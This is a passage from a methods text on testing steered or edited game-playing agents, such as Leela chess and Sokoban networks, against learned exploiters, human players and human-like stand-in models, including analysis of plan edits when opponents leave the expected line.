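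### Restarts, budgets and seeds

Researchers should save the learner before the study begins and load the same state for each arm. The saved state has to include everything that affects later learning, such as the network's weights, the optimiser's internal averages, stored games and notes. *NashPG* (2025) uses a simple version of this method, training a new exploiter for 10,000 updates against each frozen snapshot of an agent.

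Both learners need the same amount of training, which the report should give in games and in compute, because the same number of games can take more compute if the edit makes games longer. They also need equally good information about their opponents. Some exploiters use the agent's own network to predict its moves, and in the edited arm this must be the edited network. Poor predictions can make an exploiter much weaker. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it ignored KataGo's search, and 88% when it simulated that search. If the exploiter's copy of the network lacks the steering code, the edit may seem to make the agent robust.

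Each arm should use several learners with different random seeds, because training can succeed or fail by luck. Which result to report depends on the question, since the average over seeds estimates what a typical learner would achieve and the best seed gives the tightest bound on exploitability. Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters for each side of the game, tested each in 100,000 games, and kept the most successful. If the tests used for selection are smaller, the chosen exploiter should play a new series of games, for the same reason that a chosen steering setting should be retested.

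The number of learners also limits the precision of an average. Suppose ten learners per arm each play 500 test games, and the agent's true score varies between learners with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of each arm's average is then about 1.7 points. Treating the 5,000 games as independent would give 0.7 points.

### The whole learning curve

A single result against a learning opponent depends on when the researcher stops training it. Researchers can address this by freezing the learner at several stages and testing each frozen version in separate games. These invented scores belong to the agents, so a lower score means the learner did better.

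| Learner's training games | Unedited agent | Edited agent | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| 1,000 | 47% | 50% | +3 points |
| 10,000 | 42% | 36% | −6 points |
| 100,000 | 38% | 30% | −8 points |

The full curve shows that the edit helps against inexperienced opponents but hurts against experienced ones, so a study that ended after 1,000 games would report only an improvement.

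An exploiter's average score late in training is a safer measure than its peak. Rubin's exploiter peaked at 97.0% against ByteRL but averaged 90.1% over its last five evaluations. Final scores can hit a ceiling, however. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters won between 91% and 96% of games against two agents, one trained alone and one against a league of opponents. With scores that high, any real difference in the agents' robustness would be hard to see, and the exploiters' speed of learning might show it better.

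The agent's search setting can change the shape of the curve. In the Go experiments, with the network from the nine defence rounds at 256 visits, a new exploiter passed a 60% win rate after about 500 GPU-days. The original exploiter had taken longer to do this against undefended KataGo. But at 4,096 visits the new exploiter levelled off at 4%, whereas the original had reached 97%. The defence looks useless at 256 visits but very effective at 4,096, so a study of an edited agent that uses search needs curves for at least two settings.

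### Cross-testing the trained learners

At the end of training, each learner should play both agents. Here is an invented result, again with the agents' scores:

| | Learner trained against the unedited agent | Learner trained against the edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 42% | 31% |
| Edited agent | 45% | 30% |

If each agent met only its own learner, the unedited agent would score 42% and the edited agent 30%, and the edit would seem to have created a 12-point weakness. The cross-test shows that the unedited agent has almost the same weakness, which its own learner did not find. If the unedited agent had scored 48% against the edited agent's learner, the weakness would be due to the edit.

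In tests by Tseng and colleagues, the networks from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of defence looked robust because they resisted the exploiters trained against them. But when the researchers tested every exploiter against every network, the exploiter from the final round beat all the networks. They concluded that the earlier exploiters had become stuck during training.

### Language models as opponents

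A language model with a record of earlier games doesn't necessarily learn from it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with the full history available. They tried 49 combinations of instructions for buyer and seller. In most, the agent's average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

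Rewards rose more when the agent followed an explicit procedure. The agent drafts five candidate messages, while another model uses the history to imitate the opponent. The agent then simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one with the best outcome. As the history grew, the simulations became better at picking the message that would work best against the real opponent. Researchers who want a language model that adapts should therefore check that it does, for example by playing it repeatedly against the unedited agent before the main study.

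An opponent's reward may rise because it has memorised the fixed prices in a negotiation or the openings in a chess match, rather than because it has learned about the agent. Liu and colleagues addressed this in one test by drawing a new production cost for the seller each time, and their method still did well. Chess researchers can use new openings in the same way.

They also avoided using Gemini 2.5 Flash to imitate itself, because a model may predict its own copy unusually well. In a study of edited agents, an opponent that uses the unedited network to predict the agent has an accurate model of the unedited agent but not of the edited one. The edit could then raise the score simply by making the agent harder to predict. Replacing the predictor with an unrelated model would test this inference.

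### Whether a best response is too hostile

An exploiter gets advantages that few real opponents have. The second KataGo exploiter trained for more than 2,200 GPU-days against a program that never changed, and it could query KataGo's network at will. A researcher who wants to know whether steering improves Leela's ordinary play could reasonably consider an exploiter the wrong test.

An agent's result against an exploiter is weak evidence of how it would do against the average opponent, so it shouldn't replace games against engines. But an agent scores at least as well against any fixed opponent as it does against a best response, so a good result against Stockfish doesn't guarantee a minimum score in the worst case. KataGo had been public since 2019 and was widely used, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weaknesses they found. Ordinary games cannot support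 a claim that an edit is harmless or that it makes the agent more robust.

A less hostile learner can fill part of the gap. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play in general and nearly holds its own against perfect play. The paper reports the agent's results separately for each opponent, and also as a share of what a best response would win. The same calculation would help with edited agents. If a best response could take 30 points from the edited agent and an ordinary learner takes 6, the weakness is real but that learner exploits only a fifth of it.

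### When the exploiter finds nothing

A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against snapshots of their own AlphaZero-style chess agent. The exploiter learned to beat the snapshot taken at 50,000 training steps, but none taken at 100,000 steps or later. They think it never beat the later snapshots by chance and so had no wins to learn from. Yet the agent, using search, could beat Stockfish only up to level 5, so strategies that defeat it almost certainly existed.

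This failure could also bias a comparison between the edited and unedited agents. If an edit makes the agent better at beating beginners, an untrained exploiter might stop improving against the edited agent but keep improving against the unedited one. The edit would then appear to remove a weakness that the exploiter had never become good enough to test. Training the exploiter first against weaker versions of both agents, as in the KataGo attack, reduces the risk.

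Even a successful exploiter can miss much of the possible gain. Timbers and colleagues tested a learned exploiter on simple poker strategies with known best responses. Against a player who always calls, it won 1.61 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per game out of a possible 2.33, while a hand-built method won 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the learned exploiter found 99% of the possible gain and the hand-built method only 65%. Using two different search methods is therefore better than running one for longer.

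A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the method usually finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that the edited agent has a serious weakness, and that the exploiter would find it half the time. After a failed attack, the chance is still 54%. Researchers can estimate the exploiter's success rate by planting weaknesses, such as a rule that makes the agent blunder whenever a certain pawn structure arises. If the exploiter misses most of them within its budget, its failure against the edited agent is very weak evidence that the agent has no serious weakness.

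## Testing against human players

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish would value each legal move. The network played blitz on Lichess without search and earned a rating of 2299 against bots and a grandmaster-level 2895 against people.

The first rating comes from 228 games and the second from 174. If most of those games were fairly even, the gap of 596 points has a standard error of about 35, so luck can't explain it. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

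- People tend to resign when the network is winning easily, but bots play on. The network is bad at finishing such games because it gives many winning moves the same top value and may switch between plans, so it sometimes draws or even loses.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely. This idea rests on a chess master's informal analysis.

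### Ratings from separate pools

A rating describes a player only in relation to others in the same pool. Adding 300 points to every bot's rating would not change the predicted score of any game between bots, because the Elo formula uses only differences. If bots and people rarely play each other, little keeps their two scales aligned. An unknown part of the 596 points may therefore come from a mismatch between the scales rather than from how bots and people play. The people who chose to play a strong bot may also not be typical of players with their rating.

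A researcher could estimate the offset between the two pools by rating several ordinary programs in both. If each program were rated 400 points higher against people (an invented figure), only 196 of the 596 points would be specific to this network. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network against people, so they could not make this comparison.

The gap would invalidate a comparison between two versions of an agent that played different pools of opponents. This could easily happen by accident, because a Lichess bot that accepts all opponents plays mostly other bots. In the series that Ruoss and colleagues opened to everyone, people accounted for under 4.5% of the games. Suppose a researcher rates the unedited agent in such a series, then restricts the edited agent to human opponents. An edit that does nothing could seem to add 596 points, equivalent to going from a 50% score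 to 97% against the same opponent. If the pools were swapped, the same edit would seem to lower the rating by 596 points. A true gain of 40 points would appear as a gain of 636 in the first case and a loss of 556 in the second.

### Errors, time trouble and resignation

People and engines with the same nominal rating score differently when they have an advantage. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, compared Stockfish set to 1500 with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Across all positions compared, the gap averaged about 0.08. The two ratings are on different scales, so the engine may simply have been stronger.

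If the difference is real, an unsound attack hurts the attacker's results less against people than against engines. If the steered Leela network gave up a knight and left its opponent with such a position, and if Keren's figures carried over, the network would average 0.36 against a person and 0.19 against the engine. This is an inference, because each game in Keren's data was between two people or two engines.

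People also play much worse when they are short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that players lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move when they had more than half their starting time left, and 136 when they had less than 5%. The network that Ruoss and colleagues built needs about 0.06 seconds per move and hardly ever runs short of time. An edited network that plays into complicated positions could therefore beat people by using up their time, even if its moves are no better. This advantage would disappear against an engine with a node limit. A report should give the time control and the share of games that ended on time.

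A human opponent's resignation can hide damage from an edit. If the edit makes the agent worse at finishing won games, a bot that plays on will draw more of them, but a person may resign before the weakness shows. People who believe they are facing a superhuman program may also resign positions they could have saved, so the result can depend on what the researcher told them.

The effects of fatigue and surprise on an edit's measured value are harder to judge, because none of these studies measured them. A tired player may miss a refutation of a sacrifice that they would have found an hour earlier. An unexpected sacrifice may make a player lose time on the clock or decline it out of fear, but the fifth one is less surprising. Players also learn an agent's specific weaknesses. Ruoss and colleagues varied their network's play only in the first five moves, and they acknowledge that opponents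 could have found flaws through repeated games.

### Positions that are equal only for engines

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 placed within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Lichess players reached them 16.1 million times in games from October 2025. For each position, Park calculated the skew, White's average score minus the score that the players' ratings predict.

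To check that the skews were more than noise, Park split the accounts at random into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group. A regression of one group's skews on the other's had a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 that the skews carried over in full. The October skews also predicted those of June 2026, with a slope of 0.90. Most skews are small, with a median of about 1.8 points per 100 games, but 71 positions favoured the same side by at least 5 points in both groups. In those positions, players on the worse side spent about 4.2 seconds on their move, compared with 2.5 for players on the better side.

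The study is observational, and Park does not claim that the positions cause the skews. Players choose their openings, so those who enter a certain line may know it unusually well. If the positions do cause the skews, an edit could change results against people merely by changing the agent's choice between moves that an engine rates as equal. Moving every game from a skew of 1.8 points against the agent to one of 1.8 points in its favour would gain 3.6 points. That is more than the skill vector gained for Chess-GPT from the normal starting position, but a match against a strong engine might show no gain.

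People and engines also tend to reach different positions. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, represented each position as a network linking pieces to the pieces and squares they attack, defend or control. They defined tension as the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which tends to rise as the links become denser. Across 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 games between top engines, tension peaked higher in the human games but then fell faster as the players exchanged pieces. However, an appendix describes the human peak as lower, so the faster fall is the safer finding. In Lichess games, total tension rose steadily with the players' ratings and was slightly higher in rapid games than in blitz.

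The engines were much stronger than the grandmasters and had about two hours each, so the comparison does not isolate what is distinctive about human play. It does suggest how an opponent could limit an edit's effect. If the edit acts only in crowded positions, people who exchange pieces early will give it fewer chances to act, regardless of how good its moves are.

### Human-like models as stand-ins

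A model that imitates people can play thousands of games without fatigue. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, the best-known family of such models. Maia uses the same type of network as Leela, but it was trained on human games from Lichess to predict the move a person would play rather than the move most likely to win. It does no search. The family has nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its own band.

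Weakening Stockfish by limiting its search depth does not make it play like a weaker person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions limited to different depths, and the deeper versions generally predicted human moves better, even those of fairly weak players. They did not test Stockfish's skill levels, which add random errors.

A model standing in for human players should sample its moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the only good move and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A model that always plays its most probable move will find the good one every time, and will be far stronger than the people it imitates.

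Maia is known to model time trouble poorly. Its training data exclude the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds left, and it receives no information about the clock. Dziwniel and Lu trained two similar models, only one of which could use the clock. In positions where people had less than 5% of their time left, the people blundered 11.6% of the time, the model with the clock 11.4% and the model without it 9.5%. When the model with the clock was given false data showing plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. Each model was trained only once, but the false-clock test is good evidence that the clock itself affects the blunder rate. A model like Maia, used in place of human opponents, would probably understate the gain from an edit that wins by using up people's time.

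*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports games between people and Allie, a model that combines predictions of human moves with search. When players were grouped into 200-point rating bands, Allie's strength differed from theirs by 49 Elo points on average and 95 at most. A 49-point difference gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%. A model can therefore nearly match people's strength over whole games, but it may still respond to an odd sacrifice differently than they would.

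That risk is greatest for edits that produce strange play. Maia learned from games between people, who may rarely give up a knight the way a steered Leela network would. Researchers can check how often the edited agent plays moves to which Maia assigns a very low probability. If such moves are common, Maia's replies to them are based on little human data.

### Steering a human-like model

*Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that covers all rating levels. The network encodes the player's and opponent's ratings separately, and both affect how it processes the board.

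Jiao and colleagues steered this network and raised its best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%. At settings too low for the unsteered network to find the best move, steering also cut the blunder rate from 52.5% to 32.1%, while steering with random features cut it only to 47.3%. These are open-loop results from positions chosen to leave much room for improvement. The network blundered in all of them at its lowest rating setting, so its accuracy at that setting was zero by construction. The experiment did not test steering in positions that the network already handles well at a low setting.

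Jiao and colleagues chose which features to amplify based on the concept that mattered in each group of positions, such as a threat to a particular piece. Testing whole games would also require a way to identify the relevant concept on every move, and any mistakes in identifying it would become part of the edit's measured effect.

The researcher must also decide which opponent rating to give Maia-2 as input. If the match program copies each person's rating from the website, and the edited agent happens to meet stronger people, this input changes along with the steering, and the comparison mixes the effects of both. Giving the edited and unedited agents the same fixed value avoids this, and repeating the match with another value shows whether the choice matters. When Maia-2 stands in for the human players, the rating it receives for the agent should also stay fixed, even if the edit seems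 to make the agent stronger.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives another reason to keep rating inputs constant. The study used Maia-3, a later model with eight layers. Litman switched off each of its attention heads, which move information between squares, and measured how much this changed the network's support for a given move. For forks, which attack two pieces at once, raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the important heads by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. A steering vector fitted at one rating may therefore act on a different stage of the calculation at another.

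### A test of the stand-ins with 20 players

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, compared a human-like model's predictions with real people's results. They replaced one move in a game, rather than editing a network's activations, and had a person play on from the resulting position against the human-like model. The study therefore tests how well such a model predicts people's results from a position, not how people fare against an edited agent.

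Their model was a Leela network retrained on 256 million positions from human games, with the player's rating as an input. They compared an ordinary human move with two replacements. One was Stockfish's best move, and the other was the "value-aware" move, which the model predicted would give a player of that rating the best score. The two replacements can differ because Stockfish's move may need precise follow-up moves that the player won't find.

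In simulations from random positions, the value-aware move beat Stockfish's by a little over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for those rated 2400. Detecting such small gaps with people could have taken tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues picked 100 positions, 20 at each of five rating levels, where the model predicted a gap of at least 20 points. Twenty players then played 30 games each, ten with each kind of move.

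The observed gap was more than 35 points at the lowest level and disappeared at the highest. If each level had an equal share of the 600 games, the standard error of each gap would be about 11 points, so neither result alone clearly contradicts the prediction. The drop in the gap from the lowest level to the highest is stronger evidence because it is slightly more than two standard errors, although this calculation treats each person's games as independent.

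The way Narayanan and colleagues selected positions may explain some of the shortfall among the strongest players. The simulations used 64 games for each move, which leaves an error of up to 9 points in a predicted gap. If they chose positions from these simulations, many at the 2400 level could have passed the threshold by luck, because the average gap there was only 0.3 points. Luck can't explain why the weakest players showed a larger gap than predicted.

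In tests of an edited agent, a stand-in for human players could be wrong by 15 or 20 points in selected positions, and the direction of the error would depend on the players' level. The stand-in is still useful for choosing positions and rating bands before a trial with people.

### Players, rating bands and analysis

Some people do better than others against any version of the agent, and some cope better with the edit in particular. A mixed-effects model accounts for both. For each game, with the score taken from the agent's side,

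score = a + b · edited + c · white + u + w · edited + error

Here "edited" is 1 for the edited agent and 0 for the unedited one, "white" is 1 when the agent plays White, and b is the average effect of the edit. Each player has their own u and w, where u measures the agent's general results against that player and w measures how far the edit's effect against that player differs from the average. To see whether the effect changes with rating, the researcher can add a term for each rating band and let b differ between bands. Narayanan and colleagues also used a mixed-effects model.

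The next table shows the smallest average effect that a trial would detect 80% of the time. The figures are for evenly matched games without draws, half against each version, with an invented standard deviation of 10 points for w.

| Players | Games per player | Total games | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 13 points |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 7 points |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 4 points |
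| 380 | 30 | 11,400 | 3 points |

Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more games. Narayanan and colleagues gave each participant a $30 gift card for about an hour of play from positions partway through a game. At that rate, 380 players would cost $11,400, and full games would take longer. Trials with people therefore suit edits expected to have large effects. Starting from positions where a stand-in predicts a large effect also reduces the number of games needed, but the result then applies only to such positions.

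The researcher should fix the rating bands in advance and recruit enough people for each. Narayanan and colleagues had seven players below 1600, six from 1600 to 2000 and seven above, after converting ratings from different sites and time controls to one scale. Bands may matter especially for king-safety edits, because in that study's simulations, positions where a replacement move helped low-rated players often had an exposed enemy king, but this pattern did not hold for high-rated players.

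No single agent is an even match for players in every rating band. The network built by Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2895, which, taken at face value, means it would score about 99.9% against a player rated 1600. That leaves almost no room to measure an improvement. Starting games with the agent at a disadvantage can bring the score closer to 50%, and the comparison stays fair as long as the edited and unedited versions start from the same set of positions.

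### Random order and blinding

Each player should play both versions equally often with each colour, in a computer-randomised order. Randomising in blocks of four games, in which each version plays once as White and once as Black, prevents one version from getting most of the late games, when players are tired. Openings should come from one set, with a version randomly assigned to each, and no player should get the same opening twice.

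People remember earlier games, so they can carry lessons from one version of the agent to the other. Learning programs can do this too, but experimenters cannot reset people as they can programs. Having each person play only one version avoids the problem, but differences in skill between the two groups then add to the error, so the trial needs more people.

Players should know that they face a program but not which version it is. Both versions need the same name and displayed rating. They also need the same delay before each move, because steering adds computing time. Thinking time is easy to notice. In Dziwniel and Lu's study, the model without a clock predicted 3.1 seconds for moves that people in time trouble played in 1.2 seconds. Anyone who rules on disputes or unfinished games should not know the version either. Afterwards, the researcher can ask players to guess which version they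 faced and explain their guess. A correct guess based on wild sacrifices reflects the edit itself, but one based on the delay suggests a fault in the trial.

### Resignations, abandoned games and outside help

The same resignation rule must apply to both versions, and players should hear it before they start. Making people play on until checkmate tests how well the agent finishes won games, but it is tedious for those in lost positions. The researcher can instead allow resignation and later have an engine play out each resigned position against the version that was winning. Reporting the score with and without these continuations shows how much resignation affected the result.

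Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among their network's top five moves in some overwhelmingly won positions. This help could hide damage from an edit, so researchers should either remove it or give it to both the edited and unedited networks and report how often each used it.

Researchers should keep abandoned games in the analysis and choose a rule for counting them before testing begins. Narayanan and colleagues prepared more positions than each player needed so that they could replace games cut short by a disconnection. This is harmless if disconnections are accidental, but people may also leave because they are losing. Replacing those games would remove wins from the agent's record, and more of them from whichever version was winning more often.

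Players who secretly consult an engine even once or twice in a game can distort the results. In Keren's games between two copies of Stockfish set to a 1500 rating, one well-chosen move from a much stronger engine raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Keren's cautious estimate for human players is 0.63 with one such move. Supervising the sessions reduces the risk of this cheating.

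### Consent and platform rules

Narayanan and colleagues obtained approval from their institution's ethics board, recruited at local chess clubs and ran the games on their own platform. Researchers who test an edited agent should explain in the consent form that the opponent is a program, that they have altered it in some games and what data they will keep. They can wait until after the last game to describe the edit, so that players do not prepare for it.

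On a public site, the researcher must also follow the operator's rules. Lichess has a special account type for programs, which shows opponents that they are playing a bot. Running an agent from an ordinary account would deceive people who had not agreed to take part, and the site might close the account mid-trial. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to Keren. Sites can change which games bots may join and what research they allow, so the researcher should check the terms shortly before the trial and get written permission if the terms are unclear.

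Even if a public bot account is permitted, people choose whether to play it and whether to come back, so a version that is more fun to beat will attract different opponents. Inviting players and giving them a fixed schedule of games avoids this problem.

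## Testing plan edits when the opponent departs from the expected line

A concept edit, such as steering Leela away from safe play, can affect an agent's choice in any position. A plan edit targets a particular sequence of moves, and in a two-player game about half of those moves belong to the opponent. Suppose a researcher edits a chess agent so that it plans to give up a knight, let the opponent capture it, and then give mate with a rook. If the opponent leaves the knight alone, the agent may never get to play the rook move, and the researcher then can't tell from the game whether the edit changed the plan as intended.

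### Look-ahead in Leela's network

The main evidence that a chess network represents its own later moves comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studies Leela's network without search. The paper counts each side's move as one move, so the first move is the agent's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the agent's follow-up. Its results mainly concern the third move's target square, where the moving piece lands.

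One experiment used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different position. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change that spoiled the winning move, such as adding a pawn. They then reran the network on the original puzzle with one square's activations copied from the changed version. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

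They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this one pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. They then trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

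Editing the planned third move can change the agent's first move, because the agent uses information about the third move to choose the first. This effect doesn't depend on what the opponent does afterwards. But the agent can play the planned third move only if the game reaches a position that allows it. Leela's network also evaluates each position separately and carries no activations over to its next turn, so if the researcher edits it only at the first move, the unedited network chooses the third.

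*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The importance of future moves depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The probes became less accurate for more distant moves, but even for the seventh they were more accurate than on a random network. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. An edit that weakens one plan may therefore lead to a different line of play.

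Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same for the second move, which is the opponent's reply, and suggest that this reply may have been obvious in their puzzles.

They selected puzzles in which the opponent's reply was likely to be obvious. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and kept about 22,500. One condition was that a much smaller network gave the expected reply a probability of at least 50%, since the third move would otherwise be hard to predict. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, which a real opponent need not do. The 92% accuracy applies to positions with a predictable reply and doesn't measure how often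 a game would follow the predicted line.

An agent may also represent a plan without following it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on puzzles where the network found the winning move in an intermediate layer but played another. A probe still identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Researchers therefore need to check the moves an edited agent plays as well as the plan a probe reads from it.

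### Writing a new route into a Sokoban agent's plan

These chess experiments disrupt information about future moves, but none of them writes a different plan into the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wrote different plans into a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Sokoban has no opponent, so an unexpected reply can't explain a failed edit.

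The agent is a recurrent network that carries a separate set of activations for each square of the grid from one step to the next. Some probes use a square's activations to predict whether the agent will later step onto that square, and in which direction. Other probes predict whether the agent will push a box off the square. Each probe provides five vectors, for up, down, left, right and never. Adding the "never" vector to a square's activations makes the agent more likely to plan a route that avoids that square.

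Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short route. They added "never" vectors along that route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, editing one of the network's three layers at a time. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

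| Edited layer | Agent walks the long route | Control | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly changed the route, although they controlled boxes less reliably than they controlled the agent's own path. Results varied widely between the control vectors, but they show that an almost arbitrary edit can sometimes produce the intended behaviour. Bush and colleagues also added the "never" vectors at every step, and the direction vector until the agent entered the long route or pushed the box onto it. Their success rates therefore apply to a plan that they edited repeatedly.

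Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same type of agent on difficult standard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. When they stopped an edit that favoured a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it, though they give no rate for this. They suggest that the agent may have kept conflicting information about other squares, because the edit changed only the current square.

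*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce such a recovery. The agent stores its planned routes in identifiable groups of activations. Directly editing the groups for box movement changed the agent's action to some alternative in 86.3% of cases. The network extends its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and let another route replace it. The same process might replace a route that a researcher wrote in, but this is an inference.

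The closest Sokoban equivalent of an unexpected reply is a change to the level. Bush and colleagues show five examples in which they added a wall across the unedited agent's planned route, and the agent found another route every time. In five further examples, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the agent switched to it in only three. These examples are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that researchers should test edited chess agents against both strong replies that stop the plan and blunders that make a better plan available.

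### How often a line survives

Let q be the probability that the opponent's reply matches the expected one. If q is the same for every reply and the agent always plays its own part of the line, the game stays on the line for k replies with probability q^k. Suppose, for illustration, that an unedited copy that samples its moves has q = 0.6 and an erratic engine has q = 0.3.

| Move targeted by the edit | Replies before it | Copy | Erratic engine |
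|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Fifth | 2 | 36% | 9% |
| Seventh | 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% |

Suppose the edit targets the fifth move, and the edited agent plays that move 80% of the time when the game reaches it. If 36% of games against the copy and 9% of games against the engine reach it, the overall success rates are 28.8% and 7.2%. The edit looks four times weaker against the engine, even though it works equally well against both opponents when the game reaches the targeted move.

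How often a copy of the unedited network plays the expected reply (q) depends on how the copy chooses its moves. If the researcher defines the expected reply as the unedited network's most probable move, a copy that always plays its most probable move will give that reply every time. The game is then a puzzle test with recorded replies, so it can't show what happens when the opponent plays something else.

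Squaring an average q can also give the wrong answer, because some replies are forced and others aren't. If half of the lines have q = 1 and the other half have q = 0.2, the average is 0.6, but the share that survives two replies is (1 + 0.04)/2, or 52%, not 36%. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight, Black's only response is to capture it, and White gives mate, so any opponent would follow that line. The choice of opponent matters more for quiet plans, which leave many reasonable replies. Because q can vary this much between lines, researchers should count the lines that survive instead of estimating their share from an average.

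### Recording the line and the result

The researcher should save the expected line when first applying the edit, before the opponent replies. This line consists of the agent's planned moves, each followed by the reply that the unedited network would choose for the opponent. Using the unedited network in both arms keeps the edit from changing which replies count as expected.

Each attempt then ends in one of four ways. The opponent may leave the line, the agent may leave it early, or the game may reach the target position, where the agent plays either the planned move or another. With the invented numbers above and 1,000 attempts against each opponent, the record would look like this:

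| | Copy | Erratic engine |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent left the line | 640 | 910 |
| Agent left the line early | 0 | 0 |
| Target reached, another move played | 72 | 18 |
| Target reached, planned move played | 288 | 72 |
| Success when the target was reached | 80% | 80% |
| Overall success | 28.8% | 7.2% |

Both success rates belong in the report, along with the counts. The 80% is much less certain for the engine because it comes from 90 games instead of 360. The standard error is about 4.2 percentage points for the engine and 2.1 for the copy, so matching the copy's precision would take about 4,000 attempts against the engine.

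The unedited agent might also have played the planned move. With a network like Leela, the researcher can check this without playing more games by running the unedited version on every target position the games reached. If the edited agent plays the planned move in 80% of these positions and the unedited agent chooses it in 30%, the edit has raised the rate by 50 points. Editing with random vectors is a further control, as in the Sokoban experiments.

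Some unexpected replies do not affect the plan. For example, the opponent may push a pawn on the far side of the board and leave the rook mate available. The researcher should record whether the planned move is still legal and still good according to a strong engine, because an agent that drops its plan after a harmless reply has a different problem from one that drops it after a refutation.

These success rates measure only control over the agent's moves, so the study also needs the score of every game. If the opponent departs from the expected line by losing its queen, the agent may win without ever playing the planned move.

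### When to reapply or withdraw the edit

In Leela, an edit applied once affects only one move, and the unedited network has to play the rest of the line. This can turn a good plan into a bad one, because the unedited network may miss the precise follow-up that a sacrifice needs. The players whom Narayanan and colleagues studied might similarly miss the follow-up to Stockfish's best move.

One workable rule is to reapply the edit while the opponent's replies match the expected line and withdraw it at the first mismatch. Another is to work out a new line after each mismatch and edit the agent towards that. Keeping the original edit for a fixed number of moves is riskier, because it may push the agent towards squares that no longer matter. Researchers should choose the rule before the match and let the program apply it. If they decide during play, they may withdraw the edit whenever the game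 goes badly, which would make the edit look better than it is.

Under the first rule, the opponent also affects how many of the agent's moves are edited. If the edit can apply to three moves, the average number edited is 1 + q + q², which is 1.96 against the copy and 1.39 against the erratic engine. The edit could change the score less against the engine for this reason alone, so the report should include the average number of edited moves per game.

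### Scripted replies as a control

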